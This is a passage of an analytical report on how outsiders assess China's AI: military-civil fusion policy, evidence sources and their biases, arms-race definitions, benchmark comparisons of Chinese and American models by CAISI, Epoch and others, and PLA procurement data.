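# How China's AI is assessed: model capability, military ties, state surveillance and the arms-race claim

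## How outsiders study China's AI

China has the largest artificial intelligence (AI) industry outside the United States. Its companies build language models that people worldwide download and use, its armed forces buy AI for intelligence analysis and unmanned vehicles, and its police use it to search camera footage and databases. Foreign governments want to know how good these systems are and who has them, because this affects their decisions on export controls, sanctions, defence budgets and domestic AI laws. Beijing gives outsiders little help, so analysts abroad work from what they can obtain, including the models themselves, tenders, company filings, military journals, speeches and occasionally leaked files.

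Politicians in Washington tend to call the whole subject a race. The White House titled its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and members of Congress from both parties use the same language, as *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) shows. People who use the word may mean that Chinese models are catching up with American ones, that the Chinese military is arming itself with AI, or that the Chinese police are perfecting their surveillance. Each claim needs its own evidence. A Chinese laboratory could match the best American models while the army kept buying fairly simple image-recognition software. A Chinese police force could run a very intrusive system using an ordinary database and a list of rules, which no test of language models would detect.

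### Party, army, police and companies

The Chinese Communist Party has authority over the state, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Party rather than to the government. Xi Jinping leads both, as the Party's general secretary and as chairman of the Central Military Commission. The PLA now wants to modernise with AI, a stage it calls "intelligentization", which follows earlier stages based on machines and then networks. The Ministry of Public Security is responsible for policing. Its provincial, city and county bureaus buy much of their own technology, so a system used in one prefecture may be absent from another.

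Large state-owned enterprises, such as China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) and the arms maker NORINCO, have long dominated China's defence industry. The Chinese language models that foreigners know come from other companies. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen, Moonshot, in Beijing, makes Kimi, and Zhipu, which came out of Tsinghua University and calls itself Z.ai abroad, makes GLM. These four companies are private in that the state does not own them outright. But the Party has committees inside companies, state investors hold shares in many of them, and a 2017 law requires every organisation to support intelligence work.

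### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is what most worries foreign governments about such companies. It is Beijing's policy of drawing civilian firms, universities and technology into military modernisation, and of turning military technology to civilian use. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping introduced a strategy then called civil-military integration. Deng wanted defence factories to make civilian and dual-use goods, which would help the economy and make the factories less wasteful. Hu Jintao introduced the present term at the 2007 Party Congress. According to *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the policy's scope widened with the new term, from a focus on defence technology to far broader coordination of industrial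 and scientific resources.

In March 2015 Xi announced that military-civil fusion would become a national strategy, and the Politburo ratified this a year later, according to *Chairman Xi Remakes the PLA*, a volume from the US National Defense University. The Party set up a central commission for it under Xi in 2017, and the provinces set up their own. A state investment fund with "military-civil fusion" in its name opened in 2018.

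Mike Pompeo, as secretary of state, said in January 2020 that Chinese companies must share technology with the military under penalty of law. That November the Trump administration barred Americans from buying shares in 31 companies that it tied to China's policy of "military-civil fusion". The phrase was already disappearing from Chinese documents. It appeared four times in the Five-Year Plan for 2011–2015 and ten times in the next plan, but does not appear in the plans of 2021 and 2026. Xi seems to have last said it in public in 2019. "We made it radioactive," Liza Tobin, a former China director at the US National Security Council, told The Wire China (2024).

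*The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article in *The Diplomat*, makes a good case that the policy has continued despite official silence about it. The Party kept the phrase when it revised its charter in 2022, and the fusion commissions in Shandong and Hainan still have working offices. Guangdong's 2021 plan avoids the subject in its main text, but an appendix lists a forthcoming provincial fusion plan, which has never been published. McFaul and colleagues say the reasons for the silence are unclear, but they also think Beijing's goals have stayed the same.

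Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* finds that the substance of fusion survives in the 2026 plan, including "green channels" meant to speed civilian technology into military use. This is hard to reconcile with Pompeo's account, because Beijing would hardly need such channels if every company were already handing over its technology. Civilian firms remain outside much of the defence supply chain, and as early as 2019 the PLA's own newspaper complained that their participation was slow and in some regions stalling. A writer at War on the Rocks, reviewing a decade of reform, likewise describes a persistent divide between military and civilian actors. The state can still pressure a particular company, but the policy alone is poor evidence that any given company supplies the PLA. Analysts need narrower records to establish that.

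### Kinds of evidence and their usual errors

The strongest evidence is about the models themselves. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them without the developer's knowledge. A tester can give a Chinese and an American model the same problems under the same conditions, and sceptics can repeat the test. The most common mistake is to read too much into the score. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, which would raise the score, while a poor set-up can lower it. The company may also have a stronger model that it has not released. A score also gives no information about who uses the model or for what.

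Procurement notices give more direct evidence of what the PLA uses. PLA units publish award notices, which name the winner of a contract, and requests for proposals, which describe what the buyer wants. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has built datasets from these documents. The datasets leave out classified purchases, and McFaul and colleagues, who work with the award notices, warn that the public ones don't represent the PLA's purchases as a whole. Analysts can therefore underestimate how much the PLA buys. They can also mistake a request for proposals for evidence of a working weapon, when it shows only what an office hoped to buy.

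PLA officers and scholars write a great deal about future war in military journals. Their articles are good evidence of which problems the PLA thinks it has but poor evidence of what it can do, and one colonel's article is not doctrine. CSET said it studied contracts partly because most analyses of military AI focus on what states aspire to rather than what they have.

Company registries and filings show who owns and funds a company, at least on paper. The Wire China checked the shareholder reports of companies in which the state's military-civil fusion fund had invested. At least 18 of them had deleted the characters for "military-civil fusion" from the fund's name or replaced them with asterisks. The investor then appeared as a "National Industry Investment Fund", a name that matches no registered entity in China. A search for the phrase would have missed them. It is just as easy to read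 too much into the filings. The fund has invested in more than 150 companies, and having a state fund as a shareholder does not prove that a company sells to the army.

Leaked police files, and police software that researchers have reverse-engineered, give the closest view of daily practice because nobody wrote them for outsiders. Their coverage is limited, since a leak comes from one office at one time and researchers cannot ask for the remaining files. Researchers can guard against forgery by checking names, dates and places against other records, but generalising is harder to guard against. The best-known files come from Xinjiang, the western region where the state has detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a mass scale, and readers easily assume that police act the same way everywhere in China.

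Official speeches and plans carry the most authority, but published versions can omit important points. *The Diplomat*'s article gives an example from July 2013, when Xi spoke to the Politburo about making China a maritime power. Xinhua, the state news agency, published a summary that could lead readers to conclude the strategy had no naval side. Staff at Xiamen University then put the full text online by mistake, and in it Xi called for faster naval modernisation. Readers can also mistake an instruction for an accomplishment. Tang treats a goal that recurs in plan after plan as a sign that earlier reforms fell short, which seems sensible. Each kind of source has different weaknesses, so agreement between two kinds is stronger evidence than many documents of one kind.

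### Narrowing access

Much of this material has become harder to access. In 2022 and 2023, foreign users lost access to all or part of CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic work, as well as the company databases Qichacha and Tianyancha and the financial data service Wind. The losses at CNKI included dissertations, conference proceedings, the census and statistical yearbooks, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty*. Press reports relayed by BNN Bloomberg at the time linked the restrictions to alarm in Beijing over American think tanks' use of such records. That alarm cannot be the whole explanation, because figures on research funding began to disappear earlier. According to MERICS (2024), a China research institute in Berlin, the science ministry stopped disclosing the value of its major grants after 2019.

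In *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, Brussee (2026) sent requests to all 13,508 Chinese government websites through home internet connections in 14 countries. More than half were inaccessible from abroad. Only about 10 per cent of the sites showed explicit blocking, while roughly another 40 per cent failed mostly because of network bottlenecks and fragmented infrastructure. The blocking is concentrated in certain provinces and prefectures, so researchers abroad who count tenders or policies by region may find none in some places because the servers there block foreign visitors.

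Scholars told The China Project that they had been able to continue their research, and Qichacha later passed a security review and prepared an overseas edition. Stefan Messingschlager, a historian in Hamburg, describes "curated access" in China Observers' *When the Evidence Base on China Becomes a Policy Risk*. His journal article *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies* (2026) uses the term "patterned missingness", meaning that the records that remain are not a random sample of those that once existed.

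It is less clear which way this biases the results. CSET researchers argued in Time in 2023 that the closures strengthen the people who assume the worst about China. The researchers had lost source material themselves, so they had an interest in saying this. Their argument is still plausible, because it takes many ordinary contracts to show that an alarming one is unusual. Messingschlager expects mistakes in both directions, with governments overlooking real vulnerabilities and fragments of evidence feeding excessive suspicion.

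### What counts as an arms race

Scholars of international relations use "arms race" more narrowly than newspapers do. In *Arms Races*, Huntington (1958) defined one as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions, resulting from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. Because each side has to be arming in response to the other, Huntington excluded build-ups with domestic causes, such as a wish to help industry or reduce unemployment. He gave the growth of the US Navy in the 1880s and 1890s as an example of an expansion apparently unrelated to any rival.

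In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace took real growth in military spending of 4 to 5 per cent a year as normal and looked for arms races above 10 per cent. Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, applied these thresholds to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He thought the United States and China arguably met Wallace's other conditions, but that spending on military AI was far too small. American military research on AI came to about $5 billion in fiscal 2020, or 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Scharre preferred to speak of a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share of the defence budget at roughly 1 per cent and described a competition over who manages to adopt the technology.

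Wallace measured total military spending, which the American administration has proposed to raise sharply. It asked for $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, 42 per cent more than the year before, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). It will probably not get that much. Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the defence appropriations subcommittee, expects a total closer to $1 trillion, according to Beinart (2026), in *Coons: Congress 'Out Of Time' To Do Reconciliation*. That would be roughly no growth. The Senate Appropriations Committee, in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, calls its recommendation the largest annual discretionary sum in American history in real terms, but puts it at 3.22 per cent of GDP, substantially below the Cold War average. Beijing's announced defence budget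 rose by 7.2 per cent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which is below Wallace's threshold, though few foreign analysts think the announced figure is complete.

Competition over chatbots and coding assistants does not meet the definition of an arms race, however intense it is. These products are not armaments, and the leading firms are after profit, as a commentary from the think tank CEPA points out. Police systems do not qualify either, since a government uses them on its own population and no rival has to respond. Cyber weapons are harder to classify, because the same general-purpose model can write business software and find holes in an enemy's network. Autonomous weapons come closest. The Pentagon's request for 2027 included $54.6 billion for the group that develops and tests them, up from $225.9 million a year earlier. Only $1 billion of that was in the base budget, according to Breaking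 Defense (2026); most of the rest depended on the special spending bill that Coons says Congress no longer has time to pass. Even if the money came through, there would still need to be evidence that the United States and China were each buying because the other was, and China publishes no comparable figure.

### Who writes the assessments

Congress funds some of the most influential work, seeking advice on threats and legislation. Its US-China Economic and Security Review Commission hears experts and recommends laws. Kania (2023), one of those experts, described military-civil fusion in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* as part of a Chinese strategy to catch up with and ultimately surpass the United States. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up under the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned in 2021 that the United States was not sufficiently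 prepared for China's progress. It called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and closer ties with commercial suppliers. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the commission as full of industry insiders. Their interest in these proposals is a reason to check the warning against other people's evidence, though it does not make the warning false.

CSET started in 2019 with a $55 million grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and writes for policymakers who cannot read Chinese records. Human Rights Watch relies on private donations and refuses government money. It studies whether a system violates people's rights, so it investigates where it suspects abuse and does not claim that its cases are typical.

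The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has the narrowest task. It tests American and foreign models for capability and security, and it has to judge how the United States and China compare. CAISI works for one of the competing governments, but anyone who doubts its results can, at least for open-weight models, download the same files and run the tests again.

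## Measuring the gap between Chinese and American models

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI tested it the same month. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, meaning the best models American companies had released to the public. Based on the results in DeepSeek's own technical report, the lag was only about two months. DeepSeek and CAISI had chosen different benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Choices like this cause much of the dispute over how far behind China is.

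### How CAISI turns test answers into months

CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 hacking challenges. In SWE-Bench Verified, the model has to fix real bugs reported in public software projects. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, the model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 is a collection of abstract puzzles. CAISI used a set that the ARC Prize Foundation does not publish, though a few outsiders may have seen it. The other benchmarks consist of science questions and competition mathematics. These are the scores, in per cent, for V4 Pro, GPT-5.5 (OpenAI's newest model at the time) and GPT-5.4 mini (a small, cheap OpenAI model).

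| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench (private) | 78 | 41 | 44 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (unpublished set) | 79 | no result | 46 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 87 | 90 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 90 | 97 |
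| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 92 | 96 |

To get from such a table to a single number, CAISI borrows from item response theory, which psychometricians developed for exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

When a model's ability equals a test's difficulty, its chance of success is one half. The chance approaches 100 per cent as ability rises above difficulty and zero as it falls below. CAISI took results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and computed the abilities and difficulties that best fitted them. Unlike a plain average, this method doesn't require every model to have taken the same tests, because it accounts for how hard each test was.

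CAISI weights the five fields equally, and the benchmarks equally within each field. The three mathematics benchmarks therefore share one fifth of the total, while ARC-AGI-2 makes up a fifth by itself. CTF-Archive-Diamond also makes up a fifth if one counts only the tests that V4 Pro took. V4 Pro's results on these two benchmarks are among its weakest. If CAISI had weighted all nine benchmarks equally, the two would have made up 22 per cent of the total instead of 40.

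CAISI then scales the ability scores so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). If GPT-5.5 has a 90 per cent chance of solving a task, its odds are 9 to 1. V4 Pro's odds are then 9/14, or about 0.64 to 1, which gives it a chance of 0.64/1.64, or about 39 per cent.

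The same 460-point gap makes much less difference on easier tasks. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 99 per cent of the time, V4 Pro should solve it 88 per cent of the time. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, V4 Pro should solve it about 7 per cent of the time. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so the two models' average scores are closer together than the formula predicts for a single task of medium difficulty.

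Finally, CAISI converts the gap in points into time. It plots each model's score against its release date and fits one trend line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones. The lag is the time since the American line passed the Chinese model's score. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, and this gives the eight-month lag.

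A lag in months therefore depends on how fast American models are improving. If the American frontier climbed steadily from 800 to 1260 over those eight months, it gained about 58 points a month. Had it climbed twice as fast, the same 460-point gap would have been a lag of four months, though V4 Pro would still solve that example task only 39 per cent of the time. So a shorter lag can mean that Chinese developers have caught up a little, or that American progress has sped up while the distance in ability stayed the same. If the lag stays at eight months while the frontier accelerates, the distance in ability is growing. The Decoder reported CAISI's result under the headline *China is falling behind in the AI race*, but in its summary CAISI claims only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months.

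### Why DeepSeek's own results looked better

On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro roughly matched GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, a model from the American company Anthropic. On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999, about 200 points above V4 Pro, a threefold difference in odds. The choice of benchmarks alone could explain a disagreement of this size, even if every score is accurate. On the five science and mathematics benchmarks in the table, GPT-5.5 averages 94 per cent and V4 Pro 91 per cent. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5 averages 76 per cent and V4 Pro 41 per cent.

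The table gives some reason to doubt that leaked test questions are the main cause of the difference between V4 Pro's results on public and unpublished tests. GPT-5.4 mini scored 73 per cent on the public software benchmark and 41 on the private one, nearly the same as V4 Pro's 74 and 44. If leaks had inflated V4 Pro's public score in particular, its score should have fallen further than GPT-5.4 mini's on the private one. The largest gap in the table is also on a public test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, though CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score there from a subset of the tasks. Long tasks, published or not, require a model to plan and recover from its own mistakes, and they probably separate strong models from middling ones better than exam questions do.

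### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI tested other Chinese models before and after V4 Pro. In November 2025, it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the best Chinese model to date, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1 (CAISI, 2025). Zhipu made the next large advance with GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model matched the overall ability of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cyber tasks, it matched Opus 4.6, which was released four months before GLM-5.2.

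Zhipu had claimed more, placing GLM-5.2's coding between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, no better than V4 Pro, while Opus 4.8 scored 61. The change in the gap from eight months to six does not show that Chinese models caught up by two months, because the results table for GLM-5.2 leaves out ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests that had counted most against V4 Pro.

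A month later Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and for a few days it looked as if the gap might close. On 22 July, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. The next day CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published a joint test of K3's hacking ability.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relied mainly on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that repairs it, then builds the most powerful attack it can. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 reached this level on none of the 41 flaws, while the most cyber-capable models reached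 it on an average of 20. Kimi K3 did reach lower levels, and its overall score was 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2.

In a second test the models attacked a simulated company network, a job of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best models in earlier testing had finished it in six and seven out of ten. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real one would be harder to attack.

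The institutes called these results preliminary. They used a small set of tests and based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. If the tries are independent, zero successes in 41 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent. That is still far below 20 in 41, so the claim that the gap is weeks rather than months did not hold for this kind of work.

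A model that trails by a wide margin can still be dangerous. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described in *The Epoch Brief* an experiment with Zhipu's later GLM-5.3. The model built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. Someone defending a network needs to know whether a model is good enough to break in, and can learn little about that from how many months it trails the best American model.

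Faster assessments measure less. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to a translation of its report *Red Lines* in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). CAISI took a week to test Kimi K3 and had to leave out most of what it normally measures.

### Objections to CAISI's tests

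Outsiders can repeat only the seven public benchmarks, not PortBench or the unpublished ARC-AGI-2 set, and V4 Pro did badly on both of those. CAISI replies that it committed to its list of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. It has also promised a full description of PortBench. The advance commitment refutes the charge that CAISI picked tests because DeepSeek did badly on them. But the list may still have suited American models from the start, and nobody can judge that without seeing the tasks.

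To check its set-up, CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a gross error unlikely. For GLM-5.2 it used a special mathematics prompt from Zhipu, without which the scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent. It gave every model the same agent software (the program that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and the same limit on text. That is fair in one sense, but a model might do better with software its developer designed for it. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably for reasons like these.

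For the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 tests, CAISI ran the American models with some safeguards switched off so that refusals would not hide their capabilities. Ordinary customers do not get those versions. The tests therefore compare what the companies can build, and the gap is narrower for a hacker choosing between a restricted American model and a freely downloadable Chinese one.

The choice of comparison models matters most for cost. CAISI looked for American models that were neither significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks nor significantly more expensive per unit of text, and only GPT-5.4 mini met both criteria. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. These results would have been different with another reference model. The eight-month lag depends less on the choice of models, because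 CAISI fitted it to 35 of them.

CAISI also has a stake in the results. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and when it published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. That evaluation found an American model 35 per cent cheaper than DeepSeek's best, but in 2026 CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than its American rival on most tests. It also called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world. An agency that was rigging its results would probably have left out these later findings. Testers outside the government provide better reassurance.

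### A few per cent or several months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using the same family of methods as CAISI. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI's figures of eight months for V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2 are within that range.

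Other well-known figures seem very different. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, put the gap at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. It also cites the LiveBench ranking of language models.

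A small percentage difference in score can correspond to a lag of several months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated Kimi K3's ECI score at 155.5, which was 2.8 per cent below the 160 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. American models had reached Kimi K3's level between 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. The frontier had been gaining a little over a point a month, so a gap of 4.5 points equalled several months of progress.

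Percentage differences in ability scores mean little because such scales have no natural zero. V4 Pro's 800 is 37 per cent below GPT-5.5's 1260, but if CAISI added 1,000 points to every ability and every difficulty, the gap would shrink to 20 per cent while every prediction stayed the same. Percentages of tasks solved have a natural zero, but they also have a ceiling, and models bunch together below it, as in the mathematics rows of the table.

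Two indices of general usefulness or ability can give different estimates of the lag. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models for business customers, publishes a widely quoted index. The blogger scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on this index, against the 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. The blogger attributes the difference to agent tasks and short coding problems, which made up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index and which Kimi K3 was good at. It was much weaker in advanced mathematics, where early results put it behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months old. The longer estimate seems the better guide to China's general level in AI, though a company choosing a coding assistant could reasonably use the shorter one.

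Scores on the Artificial Analysis index also change when the company revises its tests. At the end of April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) scored GPT-5.5 at 60 and V4 Pro at 52. After a revision in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored them at 55 and 44. The gap between the two models grew from 8 points to 11 because the tests had changed.

### Unreleased American models

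CAISI's eight-month figure excludes models that the public cannot use, such as Mythos Preview. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in a restricted programme in April 2026, and its staff had a version from 24 February. CAISI did include the model in the GLM-5.2 assessment. Mythos Preview scored 80 per cent on PortBench, compared with 42 per cent for GLM-5.2, and 57 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 21 per cent.

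Adding a model such as Mythos Preview may not change the usual measure of the lag, which is how long ago American models first reached the current Chinese level. Kimi K3 was well below Mythos Preview, so the date on which an American model first reached Kimi K3's level stayed the same. That date would change only if one counted American models from when they existed inside the companies. Mythos Preview existed inside the company at least six weeks before its launch. Chinese companies also use their models internally before release, so only the difference between the two delays would affect the gap.

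A forward-looking estimate puts the gap at about 11 months, roughly twice the backward-looking gap for Kimi K3. scaling01 converted a score from Anthropic's own version of the ECI to place Mythos Preview at about 161 on the index, then extended the Chinese trend line until it reached that level in March 2027, 11 months after the model's launch. The range is roughly nine to 14 months, and the exact month means little because the projection relies on a handful of models and an estimated score. Still, readers need a forward-looking estimate to judge how long an American advantage will last.

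When American companies hold models back, the public gap also looks smaller without any Chinese progress. scaling01 thought this had happened in July, when American companies were hesitating to release their newest models because of legal uncertainty and cyber and weapons-related risks. Later rankings fit that explanation. Kimi K3 was third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July but ninth by mid-September, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press report *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026).

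### The figures from autumn 2026

In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3 per cent, the lowest it had recorded, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cited this figure and an estimate by Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University that China was two to three months behind. V4.1 Flash was also the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, though popularity does not measure ability.

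In early November, Artificial Analysis published scores in six professional fields that were less flattering to a later version of the same model, V4.1 Flash. It trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 12 points in strategy and operations and by 28 in engineering. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model on the list, trailed Claude by 3 points in strategy and operations and by 15 in engineering.

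By early December no Chinese model was in the index's top ten. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reported that the highest-ranked Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. The gap between the leader and the best Chinese model had grown from 4 points in January to 18.

Some of that change comes from the tests. At the end of October, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index, in which unpublished questions carry 60 per cent of the weight. Raschka (2026), who keeps a public record of the scores, warns that a difference between versions may reflect the new tests as well as the models. But the new tests cannot explain all of the change. Huxiu also reports that under the new version alone, the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 and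 the best Chinese score by 1. Prices also shifted in favour of American models. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at an average of $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01.

The ECI also suggests that American progress has sped up. According to Epoch AI, the frontier rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. Bogaart and colleagues report that Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, though they caution that it is one data point. Fable 5 had scored 160 in June, so the frontier may have gained a year's worth of points in five months. If that pace lasts, it will distort comparisons that measure the gap in months. A Chinese model seven points behind was six months behind at the old pace and would be two and a half months behind at the new one, even though it would still trail by seven points.

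None of these figures can predict what would happen if American companies slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) consider that question more important in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. China's progress comes partly from its own researchers, data and chips, and partly from American technology, including smuggled chips and the outputs of American models. During an American pause, the domestic progress would continue, but progress that depends on American technology would have less to build on. A measured lag of six or eight months reflects both kinds of progress without showing how much comes from each.

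## Who sells AI to the Chinese military

The best public evidence of which companies sell AI to the PLA comes from the army's own purchasing records. In September 2025, McFaul and colleagues published an analysis of 2,857 AI-related contract award notices from January 2023 to December 2024, to their knowledge the largest such collection in any public study. The leading suppliers were state-owned conglomerates and research institutions with old ties to the military. The researchers also found hundreds of smaller, mostly young companies that report no state owner, and news coverage focused on those companies.

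### From procurement notices to a dataset

Each award notice in the dataset names the winner and the product or service, and about three-quarters also give a price. Most notices announce the result of a tender and list up to three bidders. The rest are for sole-source purchases, made from a single supplier without competition. The buyer was usually the PLA and occasionally a state-owned defence company.

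The researchers searched for AI-related notices using a long list of Chinese keywords such as "neural network", "swarm" and "unmanned". They then checked the project titles against two more lists, one of words that marked a purchase as AI-related and one of words that ruled it out. Separately, they used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify each notice against a written definition. They accepted the result if the keywords and the model agreed; otherwise, a person read the notice and decided. The same model extracted the title, price, winner and bids, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. They call this use of language models accurate but give no error rate.

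The dataset's definition of "AI-related" is broad. It covers anything that may involve AI-enabled systems, hardware that may incorporate or enable them, and data collection, processing or labelling, but excludes medical systems. The keywords that marked a title as AI-related include "data", "software", "server" and "Beidou", the name of China's satellite navigation system. The dataset therefore mixes language and vision models with virtual-reality trainers, drones and data platforms, some of which may contain little AI. Checking the keywords against a language model offers only limited protection against this, because a server that might one day run AI could pass both tests.

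### Sorting the suppliers

The researchers identified winners by looking up their websites and business registrations, but only for the 439 organisations that had won at least twice. Many were subsidiaries, and the researchers credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent if the subsidiary named one on its own website. That left 338 repeat winners out of 1,560 winners in all. The study does not classify the other 1,222, which won one contract each and account for about 43 per cent of the notices.

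McFaul and colleagues sort the 338 into three categories. A state-owned enterprise is one that reports being owned by the state or overseen by another state-owned enterprise. A research institution is a university or laboratory outside the state-owned enterprises. A "nontraditional vendor" is a company that reports no tie to either. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board uses that last term for businesses that don't typically work in defence. CSET's version depends only on reported ownership, so a private company that had sold to the army for twenty years would still count.

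| Category | Suppliers | Contracts | Known value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The figure of about 410 follows from the study's average contract value and the share of contracts without a price. On these numbers, nontraditional vendors are 72 per cent of the suppliers and won 48 per cent of the contracts and 26 per cent of the money. State-owned enterprises are 12 per cent of the suppliers and won 63 per cent of the money. The nontraditional vendors' share of the money would still be about 26 per cent if every contract without a price had been worth its category's average, so missing prices do not explain the difference.

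The 72 per cent partly reflects how CSET counts suppliers. It treats CETC, the state-owned electronics conglomerate, as one supplier, although CETC has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries. It also counts the Chinese Academy of Sciences once, although 44 of its affiliates submitted bids. Crediting contracts to parent organisations is the right way to identify the biggest suppliers, whose contracts would otherwise be listed under many names. But it also reduces the count of state bodies, probably by more than it reduces the count of small companies.

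### The leading suppliers and their contracts

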